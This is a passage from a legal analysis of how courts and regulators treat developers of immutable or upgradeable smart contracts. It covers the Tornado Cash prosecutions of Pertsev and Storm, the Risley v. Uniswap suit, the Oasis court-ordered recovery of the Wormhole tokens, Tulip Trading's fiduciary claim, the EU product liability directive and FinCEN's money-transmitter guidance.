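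Hertoghs Advocaten, a Dutch law firm, asks in *The developer as co-perpetrator of money laundering* (2024) what Pertsev did and how his knowledge of the stolen ether related to those acts. He helped write the pools in 2019 and could not have known then about a theft in 2022. By the time he knew, the pools were running without him. The court connected his acts to his knowledge by treating design, launch and later development as one continuous collaboration that lasted until his arrest. This may be the weakest step in the judgment, because little of what he did in April 2022 affected how the pools handled the Lazarus Group's deposits.

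Pertsev appealed within days to the Court of Appeal in Den Bosch, according to Peters & Peters' *If Craig David made court cases…* (2024). No ruling on the appeal was known as of December 2026, so the 2024 judgment remains the only known Dutch ruling on his liability.

### Storm and the meaning of money transmitting

A New York grand jury indicted Storm and Semenov in August 2023 on separate counts of conspiring to launder money, to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, and to violate IEEPA, the sanctions statute. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors did not have to show that Storm personally moved any stolen ether.

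Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to dismiss the charges in March 2024. DLA Piper (2024) describes his motion as strongly focused on Tornado Cash's status as an autonomous, immutable program. He argued that users had "total independent control" of their funds and that Tornado Cash charged no fee for transmitting them. CryptoNewz (2024) reports that he also said he could not control the service or keep the Lazarus Group from using it. The Blockchain Association (2024), an industry group, argued in a supporting brief that a money transmitting business must control the assets it transmits, and that the government had not adequately alleged that the founders had such control.

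The prosecutors replied that the founders still ran the front end and the relayer system and could have changed them. The Dutch evidence supports this. The relayer registry started operating in February 2022, and the sanctions filter appeared on the front end two months later, although changes to the registry formally required a DAO vote. The two sides were repeating the disagreement in *Van Loon* about whether "Tornado Cash" means the pools or the whole operation around them. But the prosecutors had an easier task than the Treasury because, on their theory, running the service was itself the crime, so they did not need to show that a better front end would have stopped the laundering.

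The dispute about control centered on the text of the money transmitting statute, section 1960 of the federal criminal code, which defines money transmitting to include transferring funds on behalf of the public "by any and all means". According to Protos' *Judge rules crypto protocols can be money transmitters without control*, the prosecutors pointed out that Congress could have written a control requirement into the statute and had not. An obvious answer is that Congress had no need to, because a wire service or a courier always has the money at some point, and the drafters would not have had in mind a transfer in which nobody does.

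Failla sided with the prosecutors on 26 September 2024, in an opinion she read from the bench. According to Feder and Crawford (2024), in *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*, she held that a defendant need only have played some role in facilitating and transferring funds. Protos reports that she treated control as one of four tests that courts use. CryptoNewz reports that she did not find Tornado Cash "meaningfully different" from other money transmitting businesses. She also did not consider it "an altruistic venture", because according to the indictment a venture capital fund had financed it in return for future profits. She rejected Storm's claim that the First Amendment protected him as an author of code, because it does not protect what code does when it runs.

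Failla is a trial judge and was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, so Protos was wrong to call this "the law of the land". If Storm appeals, his case will go to the Second Circuit, which has since read the same law broadly in a case about people who met to trade bitcoin for cash. *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation Of Federal Money Transmitter Laws* (Harris, 2026) describes that ruling as an expansion of liability for cryptocurrency exchanges. The ruling is a bad sign for Storm but does not decide his case, because a person who trades bitcoin for cash has plainly had control of one or the other.

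### Why *Van Loon* did not help him

Two months after Failla's ruling, the Fifth Circuit decided *Van Loon*, and Storm asked her to reconsider. His lawyers wrote that he could no more stop the transactions than "stop the sun from rising", according to L33tz's *Storm Files For Reconsideration Of Motion To Dismiss*. They argued that all three crimes require a willful act, and that a person cannot willfully do something he is powerless to prevent. They added that the founders had no control over the stolen ether and so could not have conducted a transaction with it, and that if the pools could not be property, they could not be a business either.

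Judge Failla denied the motion for reconsideration on 19 February 2025. MLex's *US judge denies Tornado Cash co-founder's move for reconsideration* (2025) reports that she found the appellate decision did not bear on the criminal charges.

This seems right for most of Storm's arguments. The Fifth Circuit interpreted the word "property" in one statute and expressly left open whether Tornado Cash was an organisation. A business need not own everything it uses. The willfulness argument shows only that Storm did not choose each transaction as it happened, but he chose to keep running the front end and could have stopped on any day in 2022.

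His point about the stolen ether is stronger. The American laundering offence, unlike the Dutch one, requires a financial transaction. After May 2020, every withdrawal involved a user, a contract that nobody controlled, and perhaps a relayer. To convict Storm on this count, a jury has to find that he agreed with someone to conduct such transactions, and his inability to influence them is at least relevant to that.

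### A licensing offence without a licence

Section 1960 lists three ways a money transmitting business can be "unlicensed". Under subsection (A), it lacks a required state licence. Under (B), it has not registered with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN. Under (C), it moves money that the defendant knows came from crime, or that someone intends to use for crime. The indictment relied on (B) and (C).

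In April 2025 the Deputy Attorney General, Todd Blanche, told prosecutors in a memo not to charge regulatory violations in cryptocurrency cases, and he named (A) and (B) as examples. The writer Molly White quotes the instruction in her newsletter. The memo made an exception for defendants who knew about the specific legal requirement and willfully broke it. Raymond and Akbari (2025) report in *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness* that on 15 May the prosecutors dropped the part of the charge based on failure to register, which left only (C).

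This changed what the defence could tell the jury. Storm's supporters read FinCEN's 2019 guidance as exempting services that never hold their users' funds. The same prosecutors' office had also charged the developers of the Samourai Wallet mixer, and in that case FinCEN staff had told prosecutors that a mixer without its users' private keys probably was not a money services business. L33tz, in *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says*, reports that Failla barred Storm from mentioning FinCEN at trial because the government no longer claimed that he had to register with it. She had also warned the prosecutors that they were "walking a really fine line" and spoke of the "craziness" of how the charge now looked.

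The charge looks strange. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center asked how anyone could be unlicensed for conduct that no agency licenses. Storm's lawyers argued that (C) applies only to businesses that have registered. The government answered that this reading would let a business move any amount of dirty money as long as it failed to register. That is a good reply about businesses that should have registered, but it does not help much with a business that the government no longer says had to register.

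For the makers of immutable contracts, (C) is in one way the most dangerous of the three, because it depends on what they know. A developer cannot keep a journalist, a victim or the police from telling her that thieves are using her contract. Each message adds to the evidence that she knew, but gives her no power to stop them. She can still close the front end and stop taking part.

### The verdict and what remains undecided

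The trial lasted four weeks. In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting count and could not agree on the other two.

| Conspiracy charge | How Storm used the loss of control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | The founders could not conduct transactions with ether they did not control | None |
| Unlicensed money transmitting | Nobody can transmit money without controlling it | Guilty |
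| Sanctions violations | He could not keep the Lazarus Group out of the pools | None |

The verdict form in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (2025) let jurors choose only between guilty and not guilty on each count, with no space for reasons. The verdict therefore does not show that immutability worked as a defence to two charges and failed on the third. On the two counts without a verdict, some jurors may have doubted that Storm could have stopped the Lazarus Group, or they may have disagreed about something else. On the count that did produce a verdict, Failla had already decided that control was not a legal requirement.

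In their summary of the evidence, prosecutors barely mention the pools' code after launch. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York states in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* that Storm and his co-founders built the core features, paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million in profits. Storm also knew of numerous thefts whose proceeds, totaling more than $1 billion, had passed through the service. The conviction carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

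Storm asked Failla in October 2025 to acquit him on all three counts despite the jury's verdict. On the money transmitting count, he argued that users move their own money when they make a deposit, because their wallets send the transaction. His website only reads the blockchain and shows users how to make the deposit. The government replied that withdrawals are different because Tornado Cash alone performs them.

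The reply is accurate for most withdrawals, because a relayer submits them. But that means the "Tornado Cash" that transfers the money is the immutable pool, together with a relayer whom Storm did not employ. The government must therefore also show that what the pool does counts as something Storm's business does. The Dutch court explicitly made that connection when it held the founders responsible for whatever their design carried out. In New York the government relies on the broader idea that the founders, the front end, the relayers and the pools made up a single service. That idea is plausible, and the jury may well have accepted it, but the case depends largely on it.

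The two sides also disagree about how much of Tornado Cash's business was criminal. The government calls it "a haven for money launderers". L33tz objects that only about 10% of its total volume was illicit. The Dutch court's figure was almost 30% for ether. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, but no one has linked most of the money to a crime. This helps Storm show that he did not build Tornado Cash for criminals, but it does little to rebut the government's claim that he knew about particular thefts.

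As of December 2026, Failla had not ruled on the acquittal motion. She has set a second trial on the two undecided counts for 26 April 2027. If she grants the motion in full, that trial will not take place.

Storm lives in Washington State but stood trial in Manhattan. Prosecutors have a new precedent to cite on venue, the rule that the government must bring a case in a district with enough connection to the crime. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran an older mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found his conduct sufficiently connected to the capital and accepted the forensic evidence that he was the operator.

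The ruling offers no guidance on immutability for Storm's case. Bitcoin Fog was a custodial mixer, meaning that it took possession of its customers' bitcoin, so the case did not raise the question of whether Sterlingov could have stopped a payment. The Rage reports that the mixer handled close to $336 million, including $78 million connected with darknet markets, and that Sterlingov was sentenced to twelve and a half years.

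### The Justice Department's promises to developers

On 21 August 2025, two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, spoke to a cryptocurrency audience about cases like Storm's. Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers* quotes him as saying that "developers of neutral tools, with no criminal intent," should not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He said prosecutors could still bring charges under (C) in limited circumstances.

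Galeotti also said the department would not approve new charges under (C) against a third party if the software was truly decentralized and only automated transactions between its users, and if the third party had no custody and control over users' assets. The policy therefore depends partly on custody and control, which Failla had held the statute does not require.

Three months later, prosecutors from the same department asked Failla to stand by that holding. They quoted no exception for decentralized software, and she had already told the parties that "a control requirement is not in the statute". The two positions are compatible in principle, because the department can believe that the law reaches developers without custody and still choose not to charge them. Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* had made a similar point in May, warning against treating the department's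 change of priorities as agreement with the industry's reading of the law. It regarded whether such developers transmit funds at all as an open question.

The difference matters to a developer deciding what to build, because a later administration can withdraw a policy and a defendant cannot enforce a speech in court. Galeotti's promise covered new charges, so it did not help Storm, who had already been charged. It also covered only (C), while the retrial concerns money laundering and sanctions.

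He also did not explain how much power amounts to control over users' assets. The operator of an early Tornado Cash pool, who could have taken every deposit, surely had such control. The developers in the earlier lending example could only block new loans, and depositors could still withdraw their money, so those developers seem to fall outside any natural meaning of the phrase. The answer would be less clear if a pause also froze withdrawals. A developer who wanted to be certain of the policy's protection would give up all of these powers, even the harmless power to block new loans.

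### If a founder had left, or kept the key

Neither court accepted immutability as an excuse. In New York it is nearly irrelevant to the money transmitting count, because if the law does not require control, losing it does not affect liability. Immutability can still be evidence of intent, which could help either side. Storm's lawyers complained that prosecutors repeatedly told the jury that the decentralized design showed Tornado Cash was for criminals. A juror could just as reasonably have thought that developers who give up the power to take everyone's deposits are protecting their users. The Dutch judges acknowledged that the founders were pursuing privacy, but held that they had put it above everything else, including other people's property.

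The two approaches would differ most for someone who left early. Suppose a fourth founder had written some of the pool code in 2019, helped make the pools immutable in May 2020 and then quit, with no TORN and no part in the front end. Prosecutors in New York would have had little to use against her, because almost everything they emphasised about Storm, from the infrastructure bills to the profits, concerned running the service and making money from it.

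She would have more reason to worry in the Netherlands. The court in Pertsev's case held the makers of the pools responsible for what the pools do, and it thought anyone could have foreseen from the start that thieves would use them. Her best defense would be that she had left the project, since the court faulted Pertsev for never distancing himself from Tornado Cash, even after he knew about the thefts.

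If she had stayed and kept the operator's key, her position in New York would have been worse. The government could have shown that she had power over every deposit, so it would not have needed to argue about whether the statute requires such power, and she could not have relied on Galeotti's promise. In the Netherlands, the result would have depended on what she did with the key. If she had ignored the Lazarus Group's deposits for six weeks, the court would presumably have convicted her more easily than it convicted Pertsev. If she had used the key to shut the 100-ether pool in the first week, she would have had evidence, which Pertsev lacked, that she did not accept what the thieves were doing.

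## Private claims and court orders: Uniswap, Oasis and Tulip Trading

People who lose money through a smart contract usually want it back more than they want someone punished. They often cannot find the thief, so they sue the people who wrote the code or can still change it. Courts ruled on three such disputes in 2023. Buyers of worthless tokens wanted compensation from the company behind the Uniswap exchange. The victim of a $320 million theft wanted the makers of an application to retrieve the stolen tokens. A company that said it had lost its keys wanted bitcoin's developers to change their software to restore its access.

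### Scam tokens on Uniswap

On Uniswap, people trade with a pool of tokens instead of with each other. Judge Katherine Polk Failla of the Southern District of New York, who later presided over Roman Storm's trial, explained how this works in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc.* (2023). Anyone can open a pool by depositing two kinds of token, and the code sets the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant.

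The design suits a fraud known as a rug pull. Suppose an issuer invents a token and opens a pool with 1,000,000 tokens and 10 ether, so that the product of the two amounts is 10 million. Buyers who have seen the token praised on social media pay in 30 ether. The pool then holds 40 ether, and to keep the product at 10 million, the code leaves 250,000 tokens in the pool and gives the buyers 750,000. If the issuer then withdraws everything, the issuer has turned 10 ether into 40, ignoring fees, and the buyers have tokens they cannot sell.

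Six people who said they had lost money on scam tokens sued Uniswap Labs, its chief executive Hayden Adams, the Uniswap Foundation and three venture capital firms that had invested in Labs. They did not sue the issuers, because almost nobody knew who the issuers were.

The plaintiffs tried to show that Labs controlled the exchange. Labs had removed some tokens from its front end and held a licence over the third version of the code, and the plaintiffs said it could switch on a small fee for the protocol's benefit. They also alleged that the defendants held at least 88% of UNI, the token whose holders vote on the protocol's governance. In 2021, Labs had described the protocol on its website as a set of "autonomous, decentralized, and immutable smart contracts".

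### Why the buyers lost

Failla assumed for the sake of argument that the tokens were securities, which the defendants disputed. The plaintiffs relied on two federal statutes. The first, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, lets a buyer cancel a contract if carrying it out breaks the Act. The plaintiffs said they had made such contracts with Labs by using its code. Failla replied that people could also use the code lawfully, for example to swap ether for a token representing bitcoin. The fraud lay in what the issuers did with the code, and the law does not let a buyer cancel a lawful contract because of an unlawful transaction made under it.

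Under the second statute, the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover from whoever sold them an unregistered security. A seller here is someone who passed title to the buyer or solicited the purchase for financial gain. The plaintiffs argued that Labs had passed title because it had written the contracts that held and delivered the tokens.

A three-judge Second Circuit panel rejected this argument in February 2025 in *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025). The judges reasoned that people who put tokens into a pool keep title to them because they receive pool tokens that they can redeem at any time. Even if title did pass through the pool for a split second, the judges found that Labs played only a remote part in the sale. They agreed with Failla that the plaintiffs' theory would be like holding the New York Stock Exchange liable for every fraudulent stock bought there. They also found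 that Adams's social media posts praising the protocol's safety were too distant from the purchase of any particular scam token to count as soliciting it.

The plaintiffs had compared Labs to a company that makes self-driving cars with dangerous flaws. Failla thought the lawsuit was more like suing the payment app Venmo because a drug dealer used it to collect money. Her comparison fits a rug pull better, because the pool in the example worked as intended and the issuer withdrew the deposits the same way an honest person would.

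The appeals court sent the state-law claims back to Failla, who dismissed them on 2 March 2026. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims* summarises her reasons. To be liable for aiding a fraud in New York, a person must actually know about it and give it substantial assistance. Labs had seen general warnings about scam tokens, but those warnings did not mention the tokens these plaintiffs bought. Failla also wrote that "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist" is not assistance, since the fraudsters accounted for only part of the activity on the exchange. The unjust enrichment claim failed because the plaintiffs did not allege that Labs had collected any fees from the trades in the relevant period.

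### How little turned on immutability

Failla described the protocol as unchangeable in the background section of her 2023 opinion, but she barely used the fact in her reasoning. If Labs had kept a key that could upgrade every pool, the issuers would still have owned the tokens, people could still have used the contracts lawfully, and Adams's posts would have been just as far removed from the sales. The comparisons with Venmo and the New York Stock Exchange do not depend on Labs being powerless either, because both can stop a transaction.

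The plaintiffs did bring some claims that depended on control. They sued Adams and the venture capital firms as "control persons", alleging that these defendants controlled the protocol's operation. But control-person liability requires an underlying violation, and the courts found none, so they never decided who controlled Uniswap.

Failla dismissed the *Risley* suit against Labs but sent Storm's case to a jury, although both cases involved core contracts that nobody could change. The statutes differ, and the allegations about knowledge and profit explain the different results better than the code does. The plaintiffs in *Risley* could not show that Labs knew about the particular scams or earned anything from them, while prosecutors accused Storm of knowing about particular thefts and profiting from the service.

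A power to stop trades might have mattered if a buyer had sent Labs proof that a named token was a fraud while the issuer was still selling it. Labs would then have known about the fraud. With immutable contracts, it could only have hidden the token from its front end, whereas a pause key would also have let it stop all trading in the token's pool. A later buyer could then argue that Labs had helped the issuer by leaving the pool open, though she would still have to persuade a court that inaction counts as substantial assistance.

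*Risley* also protects developers only against claims about other people's fraud. The bZx users whose negligence suit survived in California alleged that the defendants themselves had been careless with a key, whereas the *Risley* plaintiffs identified no bug in the pools and no stolen key. The decision also does not prevent a regulator from acting against the front end, as the CFTC did over leveraged tokens. Developers will cite the Second Circuit's decision, but it was a summary order and does not bind later courts.

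### How Oasis took back the Wormhole tokens

In February 2022 a hacker stole 120,000 tokens, mostly wrapped ether (a token that represents ether), from Wormhole, a bridge for moving value between blockchains. A Cayman Islands company with an interest in Wormhole's survival replaced the missing tokens from its own holdings and later recovered the stolen ones. Its law firm, Kobre & Kim (2024), has published an account of the recovery.

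The hacker had used Oasis, an application for accessing the lending protocol MakerDAO. Oasis ran some of its own contracts behind a proxy, and its operators could upgrade them with a multisig. Kobre & Kim persuaded the High Court in London that the application could be modified to seize about 90% of the stolen assets. On 21 February 2023 the court ordered Oazo Apps, the company behind Oasis, to "take all necessary steps that would result in the retrieval of certain assets", according to FXStreet's *Crypto assets tied to $320 million Wormhole hack retrieved by Oasis* (2023).

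Blockworks' *Wormhole Counter-exploit Forces Scrutiny of Multisigs in DeFi* outlines the method. Oasis added an outside party as a signer on its multisig. That party, which Blockworks believed to be the trading firm Jump Crypto, upgraded the proxy contract and used the new code to move the assets to a wallet that the hacker could not open.

Taking the tokens did not settle who owned them. The Cayman company sued the unknown hacker in New York. To deliver the court papers, it put a link to them in tokens that it sent to wallets the hacker had used. It won a judgment in March 2024. The English court recognised the judgment and released the disputed tokens on 19 July 2024, when they were worth more than $400 million.

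Oasis seemed uncomfortable with the recovery. In a statement quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Oasis rewrites the rules for Jump Crypto*, it said the recovery was possible only because of a "previously unknown vulnerability in the design of the admin multisig access". OODA Loop quotes another part of the statement, in which Oasis said it had this access "with the sole intention to protect user assets" during an attack, and that the access would have let it patch flaws quickly.

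These two statements are in some tension. If Oasis kept the multisig so that it could change the code in an emergency, it knew that it could change the code. But until white hat hackers told it, Oasis apparently did not know that the same access could be used to remove assets from a user's account.

Oasis's operators kept the key to use against thieves who attacked their users, but that purpose did not limit the court, which made them use it against a user who was a thief. The order showed every other customer that the operators could reach their deposits in the same way, and that a judge could require it.

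### Why the court needed someone with a key

Kobre & Kim describe Oazo Apps as a third party and the court application as one for an injunction. Oazo faced the order because it was able to help. It had not stolen anything, and the order did not depend on any wrongdoing by the company. Its legal exposure was quite unlike Storm's or Ooki DAO's, and followed far more directly from control.

If the Oasis team had renounced its upgrade power a year earlier, only a transaction signed by the hacker could have moved the hacker's deposits. A judge could still have declared that the tokens belonged to the Cayman company, but no one could have carried out the declaration. At most, the court could have ordered the team to hand over its records, or frozen the tokens if the hacker later sent them to an ordinary exchange.

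A team that has no key when a claim is made is in a different position from one that destroys its key on learning that a claim is coming. Someone who deliberately makes herself unable to obey an existing court order would risk punishment for contempt. Developers who want the protection of having no key have to give up their powers before anyone has a reason to use them.

Oasis lost some trust and presumably paid some legal fees because of the order, while the victim received more than $400 million. A developer who considers only her own convenience therefore has a reason to give up the key, even though anyone whose money might be stolen has a reason to want her to keep it. Depositors also have to consider that someone else might get the key, as happened to bZx users.

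### The claim against bitcoin's developers

Eighteen days before the Oasis order, another English court considered whether unwilling developers might have to change their software to help a victim. The claimant was Tulip Trading, a company associated with Craig Wright, a computer scientist who said he had invented bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto.

Tulip claimed to own bitcoin worth about $4 billion at two addresses and to have lost the private keys in a hack. It sued the developers of four bitcoin networks. Each network had a copy of the coins because the four share a common history. Tulip said that the developers could easily write a patch to move the coins to an address it controlled, and that they owed it a duty to do so.

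The High Court judge, Sarah Falk, thought this hopeless and stopped the case in March 2022. The Court of Appeal allowed it to continue in *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023), but decided only that there was a serious issue to try. Lord Justice Birss assumed that Tulip could prove its facts and asked whether the developers might then be fiduciaries.

A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or company director, who has undertaken to act for another person in a relationship of trust. She owes that person single-minded loyalty and must not use her position for her own benefit. English courts rarely find fiduciary duties outside a few settled categories, but they can recognise new categories.

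### Why a duty to fix software was arguable

Birss began by explaining that anyone can suggest a change to bitcoin's public code, but only someone with the right password can add it to the official version on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. Tulip said that this gave the developers control, because they decide which changes to accept. Birss compared them with programmers at a bank, who look after the payment system but answer to the bank's board and its regulators, whereas on Tulip's account bitcoin's developers answer to nobody.

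He then considered a hypothetical case in which the developers secretly added a feature that weakened everybody's security and enriched themselves. Falk had agreed that some duty might forbid this. Birss thought it would arguably be a fiduciary duty, because it requires developers to put the owners' interests ahead of their own. If so, the developers could not argue that they were too loose and changeable a group to owe any fiduciary duty.

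Birss then extended the argument from a duty not to cause harm to a duty to repair it. If a bitcoin owner finds a bug and writes the code to fix it, the fix takes effect only if the developers accept it. Birss reasoned that because the developers can stop anyone else from fixing the bug, they may have to fix it themselves. Owners have no choice but to rely on the developers, so they have arguably entrusted their property to them.

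Finally, Tulip needed the developers to have a duty to write code that would rescue one owner's coins. Birss acknowledged that this went further still. He noted that it would require a code update, which is the kind of work developers do anyway, and that under Tulip's amended claim they would have to act only after a court had decided who owned the coins.

Falk's strongest objection was that developers could hardly be loyal to all bitcoin owners while overriding the system for one of them. People buy bitcoin on the understanding that only a private key can move it, and a patch that moves coins without one would alarm many of them. Birss answered that trustees often make decisions that favour one beneficiary over another and are still trustees. That answer works well for ordinary bugs, where some owners may dislike a fix that is good for the group, but it is less convincing for Tulip's patch,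 which would have helped a single owner by overriding a rule they all relied on.

The developers also denied that they had the power Tulip described. They said that miners, who run the computers that add transactions to bitcoin's ledger, would refuse to install such a patch, or the network would split in two. Birss could not settle this without a trial, but he wrote that if "the decentralised governance of bitcoin really is a myth," there was "much to be said" for the view that the developers are fiduciaries.

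### How the case ended, and whom the argument fits

The trial never took place. Tulip gave notice on 16 April 2024 that it was dropping the claim, according to Law360's *Craig Wright’s Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024). In a related High Court judgment, *COPA -v- Wright* (2024), published that May, Mr Justice Mellor rejected Wright's claim to be Satoshi Nakamoto. He also found that Wright had deliberately produced false documents to support false claims, according to a passage reproduced on LWN, a free software news site.

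Freshfields' *Self-proclaimed creator of Bitcoin found to have lied by English court* notes that lawyers had followed the Tulip case closely, but no judge ever decided whether the duty exists. Wright's dishonesty does not make Birss's reasoning wrong, because Birss had only assumed that Tulip's facts were true, and an honest owner could make the same argument. But the ruling held only that the claim was arguable, so it is weak support for an owner who has to win such a claim.

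Birss's reasoning applies better to the holders of an admin key than to bitcoin's developers. When bitcoin's developers publish an update, it takes effect only if other people choose to run it. A proxy's administrator can change a contract without such cooperation, as Oasis showed within weeks of the judgment. A court that took Birss's argument seriously could more easily find that such an administrator has the users' property in her care.

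The argument for a duty to repair fails for an immutable contract. It depends on the developers being able both to make a repair and to prevent others from making it, and after renouncing their powers they can do neither. Birss's simpler duty, not to profit by weakening users' security, could still apply to what they did before publishing the code.

It is harder to say whether renouncing ownership breaches a duty. Falk thought the developers could not realistically owe a duty to stay in the job, and Birss did not say otherwise. But when a bitcoin developer quits, her colleagues still have the passwords, whereas no one can take over from a smart contract owner who sends her role to the zero address. If she owed her users loyalty up to that moment, and knew of a bug that would soon cost them their deposits, giving up the only means of fixing it could itself be disloyal. No court in these cases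 has considered the point.

### Updates under the EU's product liability rules

European lawmakers have approached unrepaired software through the law on defective products. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software counts as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied on its own. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December.

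A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence makes more sense for a chair, which the manufacturer never sees again, than for a device whose software the manufacturer can change every week. The directive therefore removes it for certain defects within the "manufacturer's control", including defects in an update and, more surprisingly, the lack of an update that the product needed to stay safe.

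Under the definition, a manufacturer has control if it makes or approves a change to the product, or if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", even if it has never used that ability. According to its preamble, the EU directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. However, a manufacturer that could have sent a security update and did not may have to pay for the resulting harm.

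Control also affects a second defence. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the best knowledge available at the relevant time. That time is the day of sale if the product leaves the manufacturer's control then, but it extends for as long as the manufacturer keeps the ability to update the product.

Suppose two companies sell internet-connected boiler controllers. One can update the software after a sale, but nobody can change the software in the other's controllers. Both products have a flaw that lets an attacker overheat the boiler and start a fire.

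| The flaw | The company can send updates | Nobody can change the software |
|---|---|---|
| Was there at sale, and experts could have found it then | Liable | Liable |
| Was there at sale, but nobody could have found it until later | Liable, if someone could have found it while the company could still send updates | Probably not liable |
| Arose after sale, and an update would have kept the product safe | Liable | Probably not liable, unless selling software that nobody can repair was itself a defect |

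Shipping software that cannot be fixed does not protect a manufacturer from liability for the most ordinary kind of bug, one that was in the code from the start and that a good audit would have caught. Nor does the directive reduce the manufacturer's liability when a third party, such as an attacker, contributed to the harm. In the other two rows, the directive does reward manufacturers for giving up control, because a company that can send updates carries a risk that one that cannot may avoid.

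### Whether unfixable software is defective

The reward disappears if a court decides that the second company's controller, because nobody could repair it, was defective when it was sold. There is a good textual argument for this. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and judges must consider its design, technical features and foreseeable use. According to the preamble, its expected lifespan matters too. A boiler controller may be online for ten years while attackers find new methods, and a buyer could reasonably expect some way to respond.

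A label that says "this software can never be updated" would probably not protect the company from liability. The preamble states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers cannot exclude their liability by contract. If another law requires a particular product to accept security updates to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court must presume that a product without them is defective unless the company proves otherwise.

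The company can reasonably reply that the directive does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists, so a competitor's updatable controller is weak evidence of a defect. The directive also does not oblige manufacturers to provide updates, and it would be strange to call every product without them defective. Unchangeable software also has a safety advantage, because a thief who breaks into the company cannot send a malicious update to its customers' boilers.

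The answer seems to depend on the product. Software that nobody can repair makes sense in a pocket calculator, but it is much harder to defend in a device that connects to the internet, can burn down a house, and has no other safeguard, such as a mechanical valve that closes when the water gets too hot. No court has decided the question yet, because the directive is only now starting to apply.

### Why most lost cryptocurrency falls outside the directive

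Few victims of a failed smart contract could use these rules. The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. It excludes pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not result from one of those harms. When a thief drains a lending pool, nobody is injured and nothing is destroyed, so the depositors' loss is probably purely economic. Depositors might do better under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

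The rule on data allows some of them to claim in narrow circumstances. Suppose a faulty wallet app corrupts the file containing a person's only private key, so she can never spend her 10 ether again. The app has destroyed data, and the directive covers the resulting financial loss. Her claim would be weaker if a bug in a smart contract had locked her ether forever, because the ledger would still record her balance correctly.

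Many developers would also fall outside the rules because they publish their code openly and for free. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and it treats source code alone as information rather than a product. The exclusion for non-commercial software is harder to apply to a team that charges for the use of its software, such as the three developers in the earlier lending example, who collect a fee on every loan.

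Those developers could pause new loans but could not repair the code. The directive's definition of control mentions the ability to supply updates or upgrades, but not the ability to switch a product off. On a natural reading, a team that keeps only a pause key therefore does not extend its liability as a team with an upgradeable proxy does. A court might treat a pause as a modification of the product, but the team would then have control only of the change it actually made. Developers worried about the directive could therefore give up the ability to change a program's code without also giving up the ability to pause it.

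Upgrades can also bring old software under the new rules. Someone who substantially modifies a product is treated as putting it on the market again on the day of the change, which also starts a new ten-year period for claims. For example, a company that published an upgradeable protocol in 2024 and substantially changes it in 2027 would come under the directive from then on. An immutable contract that reached the European market on 8 December 2026 will stay under the older law for as long as it runs.

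## Guidance and bills that attach duties to control

The EU's product liability directive makes the ability to update software a reason to hold a manufacturer liable for harm. Financial regulators mostly use control to decide in advance who must register, identify customers or screen transactions. Drafters usually wrote these rules for companies that hold customers' money, so the definitions poorly fit someone whose key can pause a protocol but cannot move anyone's tokens.

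Suppose a team publishes a small token exchange where people trade with pools of tokens, as on Uniswap. The code sends the team a small fee on every trade, and the team runs the website that most traders use. Three versions of the exchange have the same fee and website but give the team different powers over the code. In the first, the team has a full admin key, which lets it replace the code and so take every deposit. In the second, it has only a pause key, which can block new trades but cannot stop withdrawals or move tokens. In the third, it has renounced every power.

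### FinCEN and "total independent control"

Under US regulations, a money transmitter is someone who accepts money, or value that substitutes for it, from one person and transmits it to another person or place. In May 2019 the Treasury's FinCEN published guidance on how this definition applies to cryptocurrency. The guidance did not create new law, but many developers have relied on it.

The phrase "total independent control" comes from FinCEN's discussion of wallets. A summary on JD Supra lists FinCEN's four criteria: who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has total independent control over the value. A company that keeps customers' bitcoin and sends it where they ask is a transmitter, but one that supplies an app for storing bitcoin on the customer's own phone is not.

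FinCEN also considered wallets that need two signatures, one from the owner and one from the wallet company. As JD Supra's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory* explains, the company is not a transmitter if it only creates such wallets and adds its signature when the owner asks, because it cannot move the value alone. The company can still block a payment by refusing to sign.

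This is the closest thing in the guidance to a pause key, and it suggests that a power to refuse is not total independent control. The comparison is imperfect because the wallet company responds to one owner at a time, while the exchange team can stop everyone's trades without being asked. But neither can send tokens anywhere, so the team with the pause key should pass this part of the guidance. The team with the full admin key probably would not, and giving that key to a five-person multisig might not help, because the signers together could still take the deposits.

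FinCEN distinguished people who supply anonymizing software, who are in the software trade, from people who run anonymizing services that accept and pass on value, who are money transmitters. It also wrote that if a decentralized application transmits money, the definition of money transmitter can cover the application, its owners or operators, or both, whether or not they make a profit.

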